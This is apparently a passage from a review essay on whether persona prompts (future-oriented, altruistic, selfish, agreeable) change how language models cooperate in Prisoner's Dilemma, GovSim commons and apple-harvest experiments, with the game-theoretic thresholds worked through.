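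In these studies a model makes each choice only once. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite choose again every minute in a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, where a child can have one sweet now or a bigger treat for waiting. The model earned 2 points if it held out for about 20 simulated minutes and 1 point if it ate the marshmallow at any time before that.

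The odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times higher for a child persona than for an adult one, and also far higher for a character who craved sweets than for one who was neutral about them. When Manakina and colleagues removed both age and craving from the prompt, nearly every agent waited to the end. The personas could therefore make the model less patient than its baseline but hardly more patient, much as with the investment choices. The child persona is also a strong cue, since the original experiment is famous for its impatient children.

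About 12.5% of all agents ate immediately and another 11.6% ate later. A stable discount factor does not easily explain the second group. If 2 points are worth waiting 20 minutes for, they are worth even more when only 10 minutes remain, so an agent that waits at the start should keep waiting. Some of these agents could see others eating, which made them more likely to eat too, but patience alone would not predict this social influence.

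### How patient must a player be to cooperate?

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, a player has a selfish reason to cooperate once δ is at least 0.5, provided that the other player answers the first defection by defecting for good. For other payoffs, let T be the reward for defecting alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Defecting gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later round. Those losses add up to (R − P)δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when

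δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Akata and colleagues' version of the game, with payoffs of 10, 8 and 5 points, it is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4. Passing the threshold makes cooperation reasonable but not inevitable, because even the most patient player does best to defect against someone who always defects.

A threshold of 0.5 per round is easy to pass. The lowest score on Mazyaki and colleagues' scale is 0.62 over three weeks, which is equivalent to a factor of about 0.98 per round in a game with one round a day. The factor would fall below 0.5 only if the rounds were more than four weeks apart. So even a model that impatient would have a selfish reason to cooperate in most repeated games, provided the game was sure to continue.

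The chance p of another round usually matters more, because what has to reach 0.5 is pδ rather than δ alone. The table shows what happens if a prompt raises δ from 0.6 to 0.8:

| Chance of another round | pδ when δ = 0.6 | pδ when δ = 0.8 | Can the prompt make cooperation worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | No, defecting is better for both players |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 | No, defecting is still better |
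| 75% | 0.45 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.72 | No, it already was |

If a prompt works by making the model more patient, it should change play only where pδ crosses the threshold. An equal rise in cooperation in every row would mean that the prompt works in some other way.

### Do models take the chance of another round into account?

The last three rows match the conditions in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025). In its tournaments, language models played the standard Prisoner's Dilemma against each other and against fixed strategies, with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that the match would end after each round. The models were told this chance in the prompt and instructed to maximise their total score. At 75%, when a match lasts only 1.3 rounds on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, which is the better choice according to the calculation,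 whereas GPT-4o mini kept cooperating. The difference was large, though each tournament ran only once.

*CoopEval* (2026) found that the stated chance of another round (p) made little difference to how much models cooperated in repeated social dilemmas. Akata and colleagues found the same for GPT-4, as described earlier. This matters for persona prompts because p and the weight a model puts on later rewards (δ) affect the choice only through their product. A model that ignores a large change in p is probably not calculating pδ, in which case a higher δ can't change its play through that calculation. This inference fails if every value of p tested lies on the same side of the threshold for cooperation, because even a model that calculates pδ would then have no reason to change its play.

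What experimenters tell the model about the end of the game also matters, because a known last round removes a rational player's selfish reason to cooperate. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports a Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs in which the models did not know when play would stop, so patience could justify cooperation. The models cooperated in 89% to 95% of valid answers up to round 15, which left little room for a future-oriented prompt to increase cooperation.

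### The one-shot test

The first row of the table is the clearest test, because patience gives no reason to cooperate in a one-shot game. If "you need to be future-oriented" still makes a model cooperate more, the model isn't calculating that cooperation will bring later rewards. Most likely, it associates thinking ahead with cooperation, because people who think ahead in the training text are probably also responsible and considerate.

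A company that wants its agents to cooperate may not care whether they do so because they value later rewards or only because they associate thinking ahead with cooperation. But an agent that cooperates by association will also cooperate with a stranger who can exploit it once and disappear. A patient but self-interested player would not cooperate in that case.

A model can also cooperate in a one-shot game without being generous if it expects the other player to make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) shows that models can cooperate more when they receive a signal that the other player is similar to them. If the other player will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating earns 3q points on average and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better when q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because choosing to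 cooperate doesn't cause the other player to do so. But experiments often pair two copies of one model with the same persona prompt, so the test works better against a scripted opponent that the prompt describes as unrelated.

### Final rounds and continuing games

In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison close to this test, but without personas. They told models either that the current round was the last or that the game would probably continue, and kept the payoffs and the record of past rounds the same. They used 22 versions of the record. One had no history, and the other 21 showed the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of one of seven scripted patterns, such as everyone cooperating or only the partners cooperating.

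Liu and colleagues tested small open models from seven families, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters each. They tested each family at three stages of training: after pre-training, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The table shows average cooperation rates under the two instructions, and the change in percentage points at each stage. For the Traveler's Dilemma, it shows the average claim on a scale from 0 to 100.

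| Game | Cooperative choice | Final round | Continuing | Change: pre-trained | Change: example answers | Change: preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to a shared pot | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Common pool | Extract little | 43.9 | 59.0 | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Donation | Pay to benefit the others | 61.0 | 64.0 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Volunteer | Pay for something everyone gets | 78.3 | 81.3 | +3.6 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
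| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 72.9 | 75.1 | +1.0 | +3.8 | +1.6 |
| Trust | Invest, or return part of an investment | 73.9 | 75.4 | −0.2 | +3.2 | +1.5 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | Claim a high amount | 53.2 | 40.7 | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |

The final-round column is a version of the one-shot test. In the last round of the public goods and donation games, a player earns more by withholding whatever the others do, yet the models contributed 74% of the time and donated 61% of the time. Something other than future reward must explain this. Part of it may be confusion, since these models are small and a model that picks at random cooperates half the time.

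The continuing instructions barely changed the average in the public goods game, because a rise at the second stage and a fall at the third largely cancelled out. In theory, the instructions should have mattered a great deal. In a three-player version where each contributed point returns 0.6 points to every player, mutual contribution gives each player 1.8 points, withholding alone earns 2.2 and mutual withholding gives each player 1. The threshold for sustaining full contribution is then (2.2 − 1.8)/(2.2 − 1), or one third, far below the stated 99% chance of another round. Patient players could therefore sustain full contribution in the continuing game but not in the final round.

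Only the common-pool game showed a large change in the direction expected from more patient players, and the effect grew with each stage of training. But the pool does not shrink from one round to the next, so the models weren't protecting a stock for later. Restraint could increase a model's later rewards only by encouraging the other players to show restraint too.

The result was the opposite in the Traveler's Dilemma. Two players each claim an amount, and the one with the lower claim receives a bonus at the other's expense. Both earn more if both claim high amounts, but each can gain by claiming slightly less than the other. When the game continues, patient players have a reason to keep their claims high, but the models lowered theirs. In the remaining four games, the average changes were 3 points or less, and the differences between model families were larger than the average effect.

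Even the clear effect in the common-pool game cannot be attributed to a single cause, because the continuing prompt differs from the final-round prompt in three ways. In the continuing prompt, there is a 99% chance of another round, other players will be able to see the current action in later rounds, and the model is given the goal of maximising long-run points. The first two are facts about the game that give any self-interested player a reason to protect a good reputation. Only the goal resembles a future-oriented persona.

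An experimenter could isolate the persona's effect by adding "you need to be future-oriented" to both the final-round prompt and the continuing-game prompt, while keeping the facts and the goal fixed. If the sentence makes the model value later points more, it should raise cooperation only in the continuing game, and only if the model had been defecting there because it discounted later points heavily. A similar rise in both cases would suggest that the model associates being future-oriented with cooperating.

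## Does a future-oriented persona stop a model from exhausting a shared resource?

A future-oriented persona has made language models leave more of a shared resource for later, and their groups earned more as a result. But the main evidence covers only two open models from 2024, and the persona helped far more when the prompt also gave practical advice about the game. Other researchers have protected the resource without a persona by telling models how much they can safely take.

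### Future orientation and restraint in people

A person who ignores later outcomes has no selfish reason to leave fish in a lake. Nguyen and colleagues chose consideration of future consequences (CFC) for their prompts because earlier research had linked it to cooperation in human social dilemmas. But a study that only measures the trait with a questionnaire is correlational, because high scorers may also be older or richer, which could explain their behavior.

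Future-oriented people may also be more concerned for others. *A Future Beyond Ourselves*, by Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, pooled five samples with 2,244 people and found a correlation of 0.48 between considering future consequences and feeling responsible for future generations. Both were self-reported, and the surveys' focus on climate change may have inflated the correlation.

Better evidence about conduct comes from a related trait, future self-continuity, which is how similar people feel to the person they will be in ten years. Hershfield, Cohen and Thompson (2012), in *Short horizons and tempting situations*, measured it in 176 students and invited the top and bottom quarters to a laboratory, where some played a deception game. Each player could earn $15 by lying to an anonymous partner about which of two options paid the partner more, or $5 by telling the truth. Players were told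 that the partner had already agreed to follow their message, so a lie was certain to work. Of the students who felt distant from their future selves, 77% lied, compared with 36% of those who felt close to them.

The analysis covered only 27 students, and it is correlational because the researchers didn't change how close the students felt to their future selves. Hershfield and colleagues also ran one experiment, in which some people wrote about how they would stay the same over ten years and others wrote about the world in ten years. The first group disapproved more of unethical behaviour, but the experiment didn't measure their conduct.

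Patience alone doesn't explain the honesty in the deception game. The partner was anonymous and the game was played once, so telling the truth earned nothing later, as with cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Hershfield and colleagues suggest that people who feel close to their future selves anticipate the guilt or shame they would feel from lying. A future-oriented prompt could likewise produce restraint in a model without making it more patient, as in the one-shot games discussed earlier.

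The closest human counterpart to a persona prompt is an experiment by Engle-Friedman, Tipaldo and colleagues (2022), *Enhancing environmental resource sustainability by imagining oneself in the future*. They randomly assigned people to imagine, draw and describe themselves at 60, themselves now or someone they knew, and then had everyone play a fishing simulation. According to Knowable Magazine's *Making friends with your past and future selves*, 175 students took part, and those who imagined themselves at 60 caught fewer fish per season and left more to breed. Because assignment was random, this is evidence that the exercise caused the restraint. But the students imagined their own later lives, while the CFC statements are about future outcomes in general.

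### The apple game

Nguyen and colleagues' main test, Common Harvest, has two regions where apples grow. In the two-player version, each region holds up to 5 apples and the game lasts up to 50 steps. At each step, a player can move to region 1, move to region 2, collect an apple or wait. Each apple is worth 5 points. The game ends early if both regions are empty, and the depletion time is the step at which this happens.

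At each step, a region regrows one apple with a probability equal to the number of apples left divided by the maximum:

| Apples left in the region | Chance that one regrows at each step | Average wait for the next apple |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 steps |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 steps |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 steps |
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 steps |
| 0 | 0 | It never comes |

Suppose each player has one region, both regions start full, and apples regrow after the harvest in each step. A player who collects at every step takes the first apple and leaves 4, so the region has an 80% chance of refilling. Eventually it fails to refill, and the chances then get worse. On average, the region is empty after about 11 steps, and the player has collected about 11 apples. A player who collects only when the region is full always leaves 4 apples, so it collects at about 80% of steps, or about 40 apples over the whole game.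 Two players who wait for full regions earn about 400 points in total, compared with about 115 for two who collect at every step.

How patient does a player have to be to hold back? Each apple left in a region that isn't full adds 0.2 to the chance of another, so it yields an average return of 20% per step. A player with a region to itself should leave apples there if

1.2δ ≥ 1, so δ ≥ 0.83

where δ is the discount factor per step and enough steps remain for the apples to regrow. This is not a demanding threshold. In the money choices described earlier, even the lowest score was equivalent to about 0.98 per day.

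Restraint is risky because the other player may take the apples first. If only one apple is left and q is the chance that the other player doesn't take it before the next step, waiting is worthwhile only if qδ, rather than δ alone, reaches roughly 0.83. Even a perfectly patient player should take the last apple if the other player has more than about a one-in-six chance of taking it first. A model may strip a region because it discounts later apples heavily, because it predicts that the other player will take them, or because it fails to work out what happens when the apples run out. The CFC prompts directly address only the discounting.

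### What the three prompts did

Nguyen and colleagues compared three kinds of agent, running on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. All three had the goal and the practical guidance (the "basic rationale") described earlier, and a memory of the five most recent steps. The self-interest agent, which had no trait, was the baseline for the CFC-Short and CFC-Long agents.

Nguyen and colleagues ran 20 two-player games for each condition. The results were:

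- Self-interest agents picked the regions bare early and earned little.
- CFC-Short agents were greedier still.
- CFC-Long agents held back when apples were running out. They waited for regrowth or moved to check the other region, so the apples lasted longer and the two players earned more in total.

The averages appear only in a bar chart, but most of the differences marked there were highly significant (p ≤ 0.0001). Both prompts moved behaviour away from the baseline in the expected direction, so the gap between them did not come from CFC-Short alone.

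The self-interest agents did badly even at their own goal of earning as much as possible. Over 50 steps, an agent earns the most by holding back, unless the other player is likely to take whatever is left. The long-term statements may therefore have worked by prompting the model to consider how its next move would affect the apples, without changing how much it valued later points.

A good result requires both late depletion and high reward. Depletion time alone isn't enough to judge how well agents play, because an agent that never picks an apple keeps the regions full but earns nothing.

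### Did the trait or the advice do the work?

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the agents without the basic rationale. The table shows how much adding the rationale changed the two players' total reward and the depletion time.

| Model | Agent | Change in reward (points) | Change in depletion time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Self-interest | +8.0 | +6.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | CFC-Short | +4.25 | +0.5 |
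| Llama-3.1-70B | CFC-Long | +30.75 | +0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Self-interest | −1.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | CFC-Short | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | CFC-Long | +43.75 | +10.0 |

The rationale added about 6 apples for the CFC-Long agents on Llama and about 9 on Qwen, but less than 2 for any other agent. CFC-Long's advantage over self-interest was 22.75 points larger with the rationale than without it on Llama, and 44.75 points larger on Qwen.

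A plausible explanation is that the rationale and the trait supply different parts of the reasoning. The rationale warns against irreversible damage, which in this game comes from taking a region's last apple. The trait gives the model a reason to accept a loss now to avoid that damage. The warning alone was not enough, because self-interest agents had it too and still depleted the regions early.

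The depletion times only partly support this explanation. On Qwen, the rationale made the apples last 10 steps longer for the CFC-Long agents, which fits greater restraint. On Llama, it delayed depletion by only 0.3 steps but still added 30.75 points, so those agents mostly collected more apples in about the same time. Part of that gain probably came from better play, such as fewer wasted moves, rather than greater concern for the future.

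These differences don't show how much effect the trait had by itself. Measuring that would require comparing the scores of the CFC-Long and self-interest agents without the rationale. The experiment also had no control prompt of similar length, so some of the effect could come from the extra text alone.

A clearer test would have each region regrow an apple with a probability of 0.8 whether it held four apples or none. Leaving apples would then bring no benefit, so a patient player should pick them as fast as possible. If the CFC-Long agents still held back, they would be associating concern for the future with taking little, without working out when taking little helps.

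### Fish, pasture and pollution

Nguyen and colleagues next let the agents reason and talk. They used three five-player scenarios modelled on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In GovSim's fishery, five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. A full game lasts 12 months. The other two scenarios use the same arithmetic, with shepherds grazing sheep on a shared pasture and factory owners polluting a shared river.

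A full lake can sustain a total catch of 50 tons a month, or 10 tons for each of the five fishers. If each takes 20 tons, they empty the lake in the first month, before they have had a chance to talk.

In all three scenarios, over 20 runs, groups of agents with the CFC-Long prompt used the resource more sustainably than self-interest groups and harvested more in total. The model, Llama-3-70B, had a lot of room for improvement, because it had never got past the first month with the baseline prompt in Piatti and colleagues' tests.

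The CFC agents also used words such as "sustainability" and "long-term" more often in conversation. This is weak evidence of a change in reasoning, since their prompt described distant consequences and models readily repeat words from their prompts. The larger harvests are better evidence, because an agent can't produce them just by repeating words.

### Telling models what happens if everyone does it

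Piatti and colleagues' baseline prompt already told each fisher to optimise income "in the long run over many months". Most of the 15 models they tested still exhausted the resource, so stating a long-term goal was evidently not enough to prevent this. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs across the three scenarios, while Llama-3-70B never did.

Piatti and colleagues thought that the models failed to work out the long-term effects of greedy choices. They tested the models separately on questions about the simulation, including one about how much to harvest without a group discussion. Accuracy on that question accounted for 92% of the variation in how long different models' groups survived. This is a correlation across models, and more capable models may differ in other ways, such as how well they negotiate. But it suggests that many groups failed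 because of poor reasoning rather than impatience.

Their remedy draws on universalization, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?". Before each choice, the software added a sentence to the agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. To find the limit, the software calculates the largest total catch x that lets the stock h recover to its present size. When the remaining stock doubles,

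2(h − x) ≥ h, so x ≤ h/2

With 100 tons in the lake, the limit is 50 tons, or 10 per fisher. With 60 tons, it is 30 tons, or 6 per fisher.

The sentence lengthened survival by an average of 4 months, excluding two cases already at the maximum. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B's survival rose from 1 month to 12 in all five runs. Claude 3 Haiku did the same, but Llama-2-13B still failed in the first month.

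Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery tests in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* and found a similar pattern, with three runs for each condition. The warning raised GPT-4o-mini's survival from 1 month to 12. GPT-4o survived for 12 months even without the warning, but its fishers caught an average of only 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120. With the warning, they caught 116. The same sentence therefore reduced both overfishing and underfishing. A persona prompt about patience lacks the warning's number and gives a model that underfishes no reason to catch more.

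The universalization prompt therefore supplies most of the answer. It works more like the stated goal in the earlier lake example than like a trait, because the software does the arithmetic and the model only has to act on the result. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the sentence out of its own GovSim tests because it would give the agents reasoning that they are supposed to produce themselves. This doesn't matter to someone managing a real fishery, as long as the number is right. But writing the sentence requires knowing how fast the fish breed, which the CFC statements do not.

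*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes Nguyen and colleagues' method as another way to improve long-term reasoning. If that is right, the trait and the universalization sentence both work by making the model consider how its catch affects the stock, and the trait simply leaves more for the model to work out. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the two prompts directly, so we can't tell from their results which protects the resource better.

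Changing the story can have just as large an effect. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a shared house where residents must clear away rubbish before it makes the house unlivable. The mathematics is equivalent, but GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, which had lasted one and two months in the fishery, now lasted all 12. Neither had a persona or a warning about the limit. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion as a reason, and they noticed agents discussing rotas, as people do with household chores. Longer survival alone is therefore not evidence that a model has become more patient.

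### Do restrained agents get exploited?

Most groups outside the laboratory will not consist of identical far-sighted agents. Nguyen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to test mixed groups of nine agents in Common Harvest, with up to 10 apples per region and up to 200 steps. Each group had between one and eight CFC-Long agents, and the rest were self-interest agents. Groups with more CFC-Long agents tended to earn more in total.

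A group's common reward does not show whether some agents exploited others. For example, if five self-interest agents and four CFC-Long agents earned 150 points together, each agent might have earned about 17, or the self-interest agents might have earned 26 each and the CFC-Long agents 5 each. Nguyen and colleagues report only the common reward for these mixed groups, so it is unclear who benefited from the restraint. If the self-interest agents benefited most, the owner of a CFC-Long agent would have a reason to remove its persona.

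GovSim provides some evidence on how a persona affects the use of a shared resource, though it did not test a future-oriented one. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer whose prompt told it to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53% to 33%, and the average harvest per agent fell by almost half. The score for how equally agents shared the harvest fell from 94 to 72, where 100 means perfectly equal. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take less.

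Conversation helped in Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups too. When one copy of GPT-4o-mini was grouped with four copies of DeepSeek-V3, it overfished in the first month, then cut its catch after the others proposed a limit. Every group with this mix lasted the full year. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini, only one run in three lasted that long, and with three copies the lake collapsed in the first month. The DeepSeek agents sometimes fished below the sustainable level to make up for the others' overfishing.

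In Nguyen and colleagues' apple game, players can only move, collect or wait, so they can't agree on a limit or complain about a greedy neighbour. This probably makes restrained agents easier to exploit than in GovSim. An experimenter could check this by reporting the average reward for each type of agent in the mixed groups.

### Newer models

Both models in the apple game date from 2024, and models have improved a lot since. A future-oriented persona may add little to stronger models. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo kept the fishery going for 12 months without help and caught at least 119 of the possible 120 tons per fisher. A persona couldn't have noticeably improved these results, but it could have made the models fish too little.

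That ceiling applies to the fishery and may not hold elsewhere. Piatti and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo lasted 12 months in every fishery run but only 2 months on average in the pasture scenario, which has the same arithmetic. They suggest that the pasture is harder because the model has to keep track of both sheep and grass.

Later studies have used newer models but mostly changed something other than the agents' patience. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with GPT-4.1 and three other models to test the effect of relationships between agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets agents write their own laws and cites other work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation. Testing these changes can't show whether the CFC statements would still help.

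An experimenter can only test this with a shared resource that a current model still exhausts without a persona. Models that reason better may still exhaust one. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and others in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

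## Do prompts for altruism, selfishness or a personality change how much a model cooperates?

Prompts that describe a selfish or quarrelsome character can cut a model's cooperation sharply, in some cases to zero. Prompts that describe a kind character often raise it by less, mainly because many models already cooperate a lot without them. Both kinds of prompt also bear more directly on the choice to cooperate than the future-oriented statements do, since a model can act on "you are selfish" without working out how apples regrow.

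### Three sentences about payoffs

The early work came from economists who wanted to know whether a model could stand in for a person with given preferences. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, used dictator games in which the dictator picks one of two fixed divisions. In one game of this kind, the dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave the other player 700. Each persona was a single sentence, and each sentence implies a choice:

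- "You only care about your own payoff." This dictator takes the 600.
- "You only care about the total payoff of both players." This one takes the 500, because the total is then 1,200 and not 900.
- "You only care about fairness between players." This one also takes the 500, because the gap between the players is then 200 and not 300.

The 2023 version of the paper used GPT-3, and only the newer variants followed the persona sentences. The older ones chose the same way whatever the persona. Horton and colleagues have since rerun the games 100 times each on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek, which nearly always chose as the sentence implied. Among the few exceptions, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek did not follow the fairness sentence when the more equal option was spiteful.

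Without a persona, Llama-3-70B leaned towards selfish choices and the other three models towards the larger total. Because GPT-4o already favoured the larger total, telling it to care about the total changed its choices little, but telling it to care only about itself changed them a lot. None of the four models chose much like the people in the original experiment, even though their training data almost certainly include its results.

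They then mixed the three personas to match people's choices, using the fitting method that Manning and Horton applied to the shekel game. For GPT-4o, the best mixture was 53% self-interested, 37% concerned with the total and 10% concerned with fairness. On two-stage games not used for fitting, the mixtures roughly halved the average squared error, from 0.182 without personas to 0.094.

Each of the three sentences states a goal rather than a trait. The near-perfect results show that these models can follow an instruction about payoffs, which is very different from choosing moves based on a description of a character.

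### Characters who have never heard of the payoffs

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, wrote personas that don't refer to the payoffs at all, so that the same text would fit any game. They wrote three for each of four stances:

- Altruistic: a selfless philanthropist, a compassionate social worker and a devoted environmentalist.
- Cooperative: a helpful team player, a diplomatic negotiator and a community organiser.
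- Selfish: a cunning strategist, a shrewd businessperson and a calculating politician.
- Competitive: a ruthless equities trader, a fiercely competitive athlete and an ambitious entrepreneur.

A control group had "You are a participant in a psychology experiment", "You are a helpful assistant" or no text. The environmentalist persona, which protects the planet for future generations "even at personal cost", is the closest in the set to a future-oriented character. The published averages cover whole groups, so we don't know how this persona played.

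They combined each of the 15 texts with 30 random draws of incidental features, such as capital letters, the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice. This gave 450 simulated participants. The incidental features serve the same role as differences in age or income in a human sample. Three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 each played all 450 participants at two temperatures.

The repeated game was a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $7 and the other player got nothing. The table shows average results over about 29,000 repeated games and 7,900 one-shot dictator games.

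| Persona | Rounds in which the model cooperated | Share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The personas rank in the same order in both games, but they differ more clearly in the dictator game. The gap between altruistic and competitive personas is 33 percentage points in the repeated game and 41 in the dictator game. Individual results also varied much more in the repeated game, so the gap there is about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with about 1.9 in the dictator game.

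The altruistic personas were not very altruistic, though. Most gave exactly half, as a fair person would, when a selfless person could have given everything. They also did not give more than the cooperative personas by a statistically significant margin.

### Why the one-shot game followed the prompts better

A purely selfish player gives nothing in a dictator game, but in a repeated game the best selfish move depends on the partner. Phelps and Russell used four scripted partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit for tat, copying the other player's previous move. Of those two, one opened by cooperating and the other by defecting.

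An ideally selfish player who knows which partner it faces never cooperates with one whose moves are fixed in advance. Its best plan against a tit-for-tat partner that opens by cooperating is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the last, which earns $32, compared with $22 for defecting throughout. Cooperating until the last round is also best against the tit-for-tat partner that opens by defecting. Averaged over the four partners, this player cooperates in 42% of rounds, almost exactly the 41% in the table.

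The selfish personas' play against each partner is evidence that they failed to be selfish, though their average cooperation rate is not. With these personas, the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated more with the unconditional cooperator than with the unconditional defector. A selfish player would defect against both, because it has nothing to gain from cooperating with either. Like most of the other personas, the selfish ones reciprocated cooperation, but less often.

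The next table shows how strongly each persona responded to its partner. Each figure is the odds of cooperating with the friendlier tit-for-tat partner, divided by the odds of cooperating with the unconditional defector. With a ratio of 6.8, for example, a persona that had a 30% chance of cooperating with the defector would have a 74% chance of cooperating with the tit-for-tat partner.

| Persona | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
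|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Cooperative | 3.8 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Control | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Selfish | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Competitive | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The control group rewarded cooperative partners much as the cooperative personas did, so Phelps and Russell suggest that these models may cooperate conditionally by default. The partner's behavior also affected cooperation more than an altruistic persona did. In the June version, an altruistic prompt multiplied the odds of cooperating with an uncooperative partner by only about 1.5 compared with the control group, while the control group's odds of cooperating were 3.6 times as high with a friendly partner as with a defector. Ratios below 2 missed the strict threshold for significance.

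The November version came closest to unconditional altruism. Its altruistic personas cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner, including the one that always defected.

### Agreeableness from 1 to 5

Researchers can vary a character more systematically with the Big Five personality traits, changing one trait while holding the other four constant. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*. They first gave each model a 44-item personality questionnaire 20 times. All three scored about 4.2 or 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.66.

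The models then played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, in 100 trials, against five scripted opponents. One always cooperated, one always defected, one played tit for tat, one played at random, and one cooperated until the model defected and then defected in every later round. Sakai and colleagues compared how the models played with no personality text, with their own personality scores in the prompt, and with one of those scores changed to 1 or 5.

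With agreeableness set to 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. GPT-3.5 still cooperated sometimes, but less than with any other setting. Changing the other four traits made little difference, except that extraversion affected GPT-3.5, though less than agreeableness did.

Agreeableness may appear to govern cooperation in language models because its prompts describe cooperation directly, the same overlap in vocabulary seen in the graded adjectives. Each score came with a sentence in plain English. The sentence for the lowest agreeableness is "You are highly competitive and skeptical, strongly prioritizing self-interest and being confrontational," while the one for the highest describes someone "highly cooperative and trusting". No other trait's sentences mention cooperation, trust or self-interest. The one for low extraversion, for instance, describes a preference for solitude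 and quiet.

The same goes for conscientiousness, the Big Five trait nearest to future orientation. The prompt sentences for this trait describe being organised or spontaneous. A model would have to reason from orderliness to long-term thinking and then to cooperation, so a null result is unsurprising.

The sentences also explain why lowering agreeableness had a larger effect than raising it. A score of 4.27 already produces "generally cooperative and trusting", so raising it to 5 changes little more than "generally" to "highly", while lowering it to 1 reverses the description. Giving a model its own scores also meant describing it as generally cooperative, so that prompt wasn't neutral. With this prompt, cooperation rose or stayed about the same in all three models.

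### No room at the top

A ceiling effect occurs when the baseline is so high that a treatment has little room to raise it. If a model cooperates in 95% of rounds without a persona, a kind persona can add at most 5 percentage points, while a selfish one can subtract up to 95. Comparing the two changes can therefore make selfish prompts look much more powerful than kind ones even if they aren't.

The problem begins well before the limit. Suppose a persona raises the model's raw score for "cooperate" by one unit relative to "defect", as in the earlier temperature example. A model that would otherwise cooperate 50% of the time now does so 73% of the time, but one that starts at 95% only reaches 98%. A one-unit decrease would take that second model down to 87%.

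Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) ran into this ceiling in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies in plain language, with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, instead of choosing each move. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each attitude and style of prompt, and GPT-4o turned them into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. The attitude therefore affects only the writing of the strategy, which a person can read before the matches.

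With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with one another in 100% of rounds, to the nearest percent. Its neutral strategies did so in 99% of rounds, so asking for a cooperative strategy could raise the rate very little. Aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent's attitude.

Willis and colleagues also ran matches in which each move had a 10% chance of flipping, which lets us check whether the ceiling is hiding a real difference between "cooperative" and "neutral". Two players who always try to cooperate would average 2.89 points a round in these matches. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 2.62 against each other and its neutral ones 2.55. Claude's cooperative strategies averaged 2.07, below the 2.31 of its neutral ones. Asking for cooperative strategies hardly helped, even though scores had plenty of room to rise. So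 these models seem to write much the same strategies for both words, perhaps because fine-tuning has led them to treat cooperation as neutral play.

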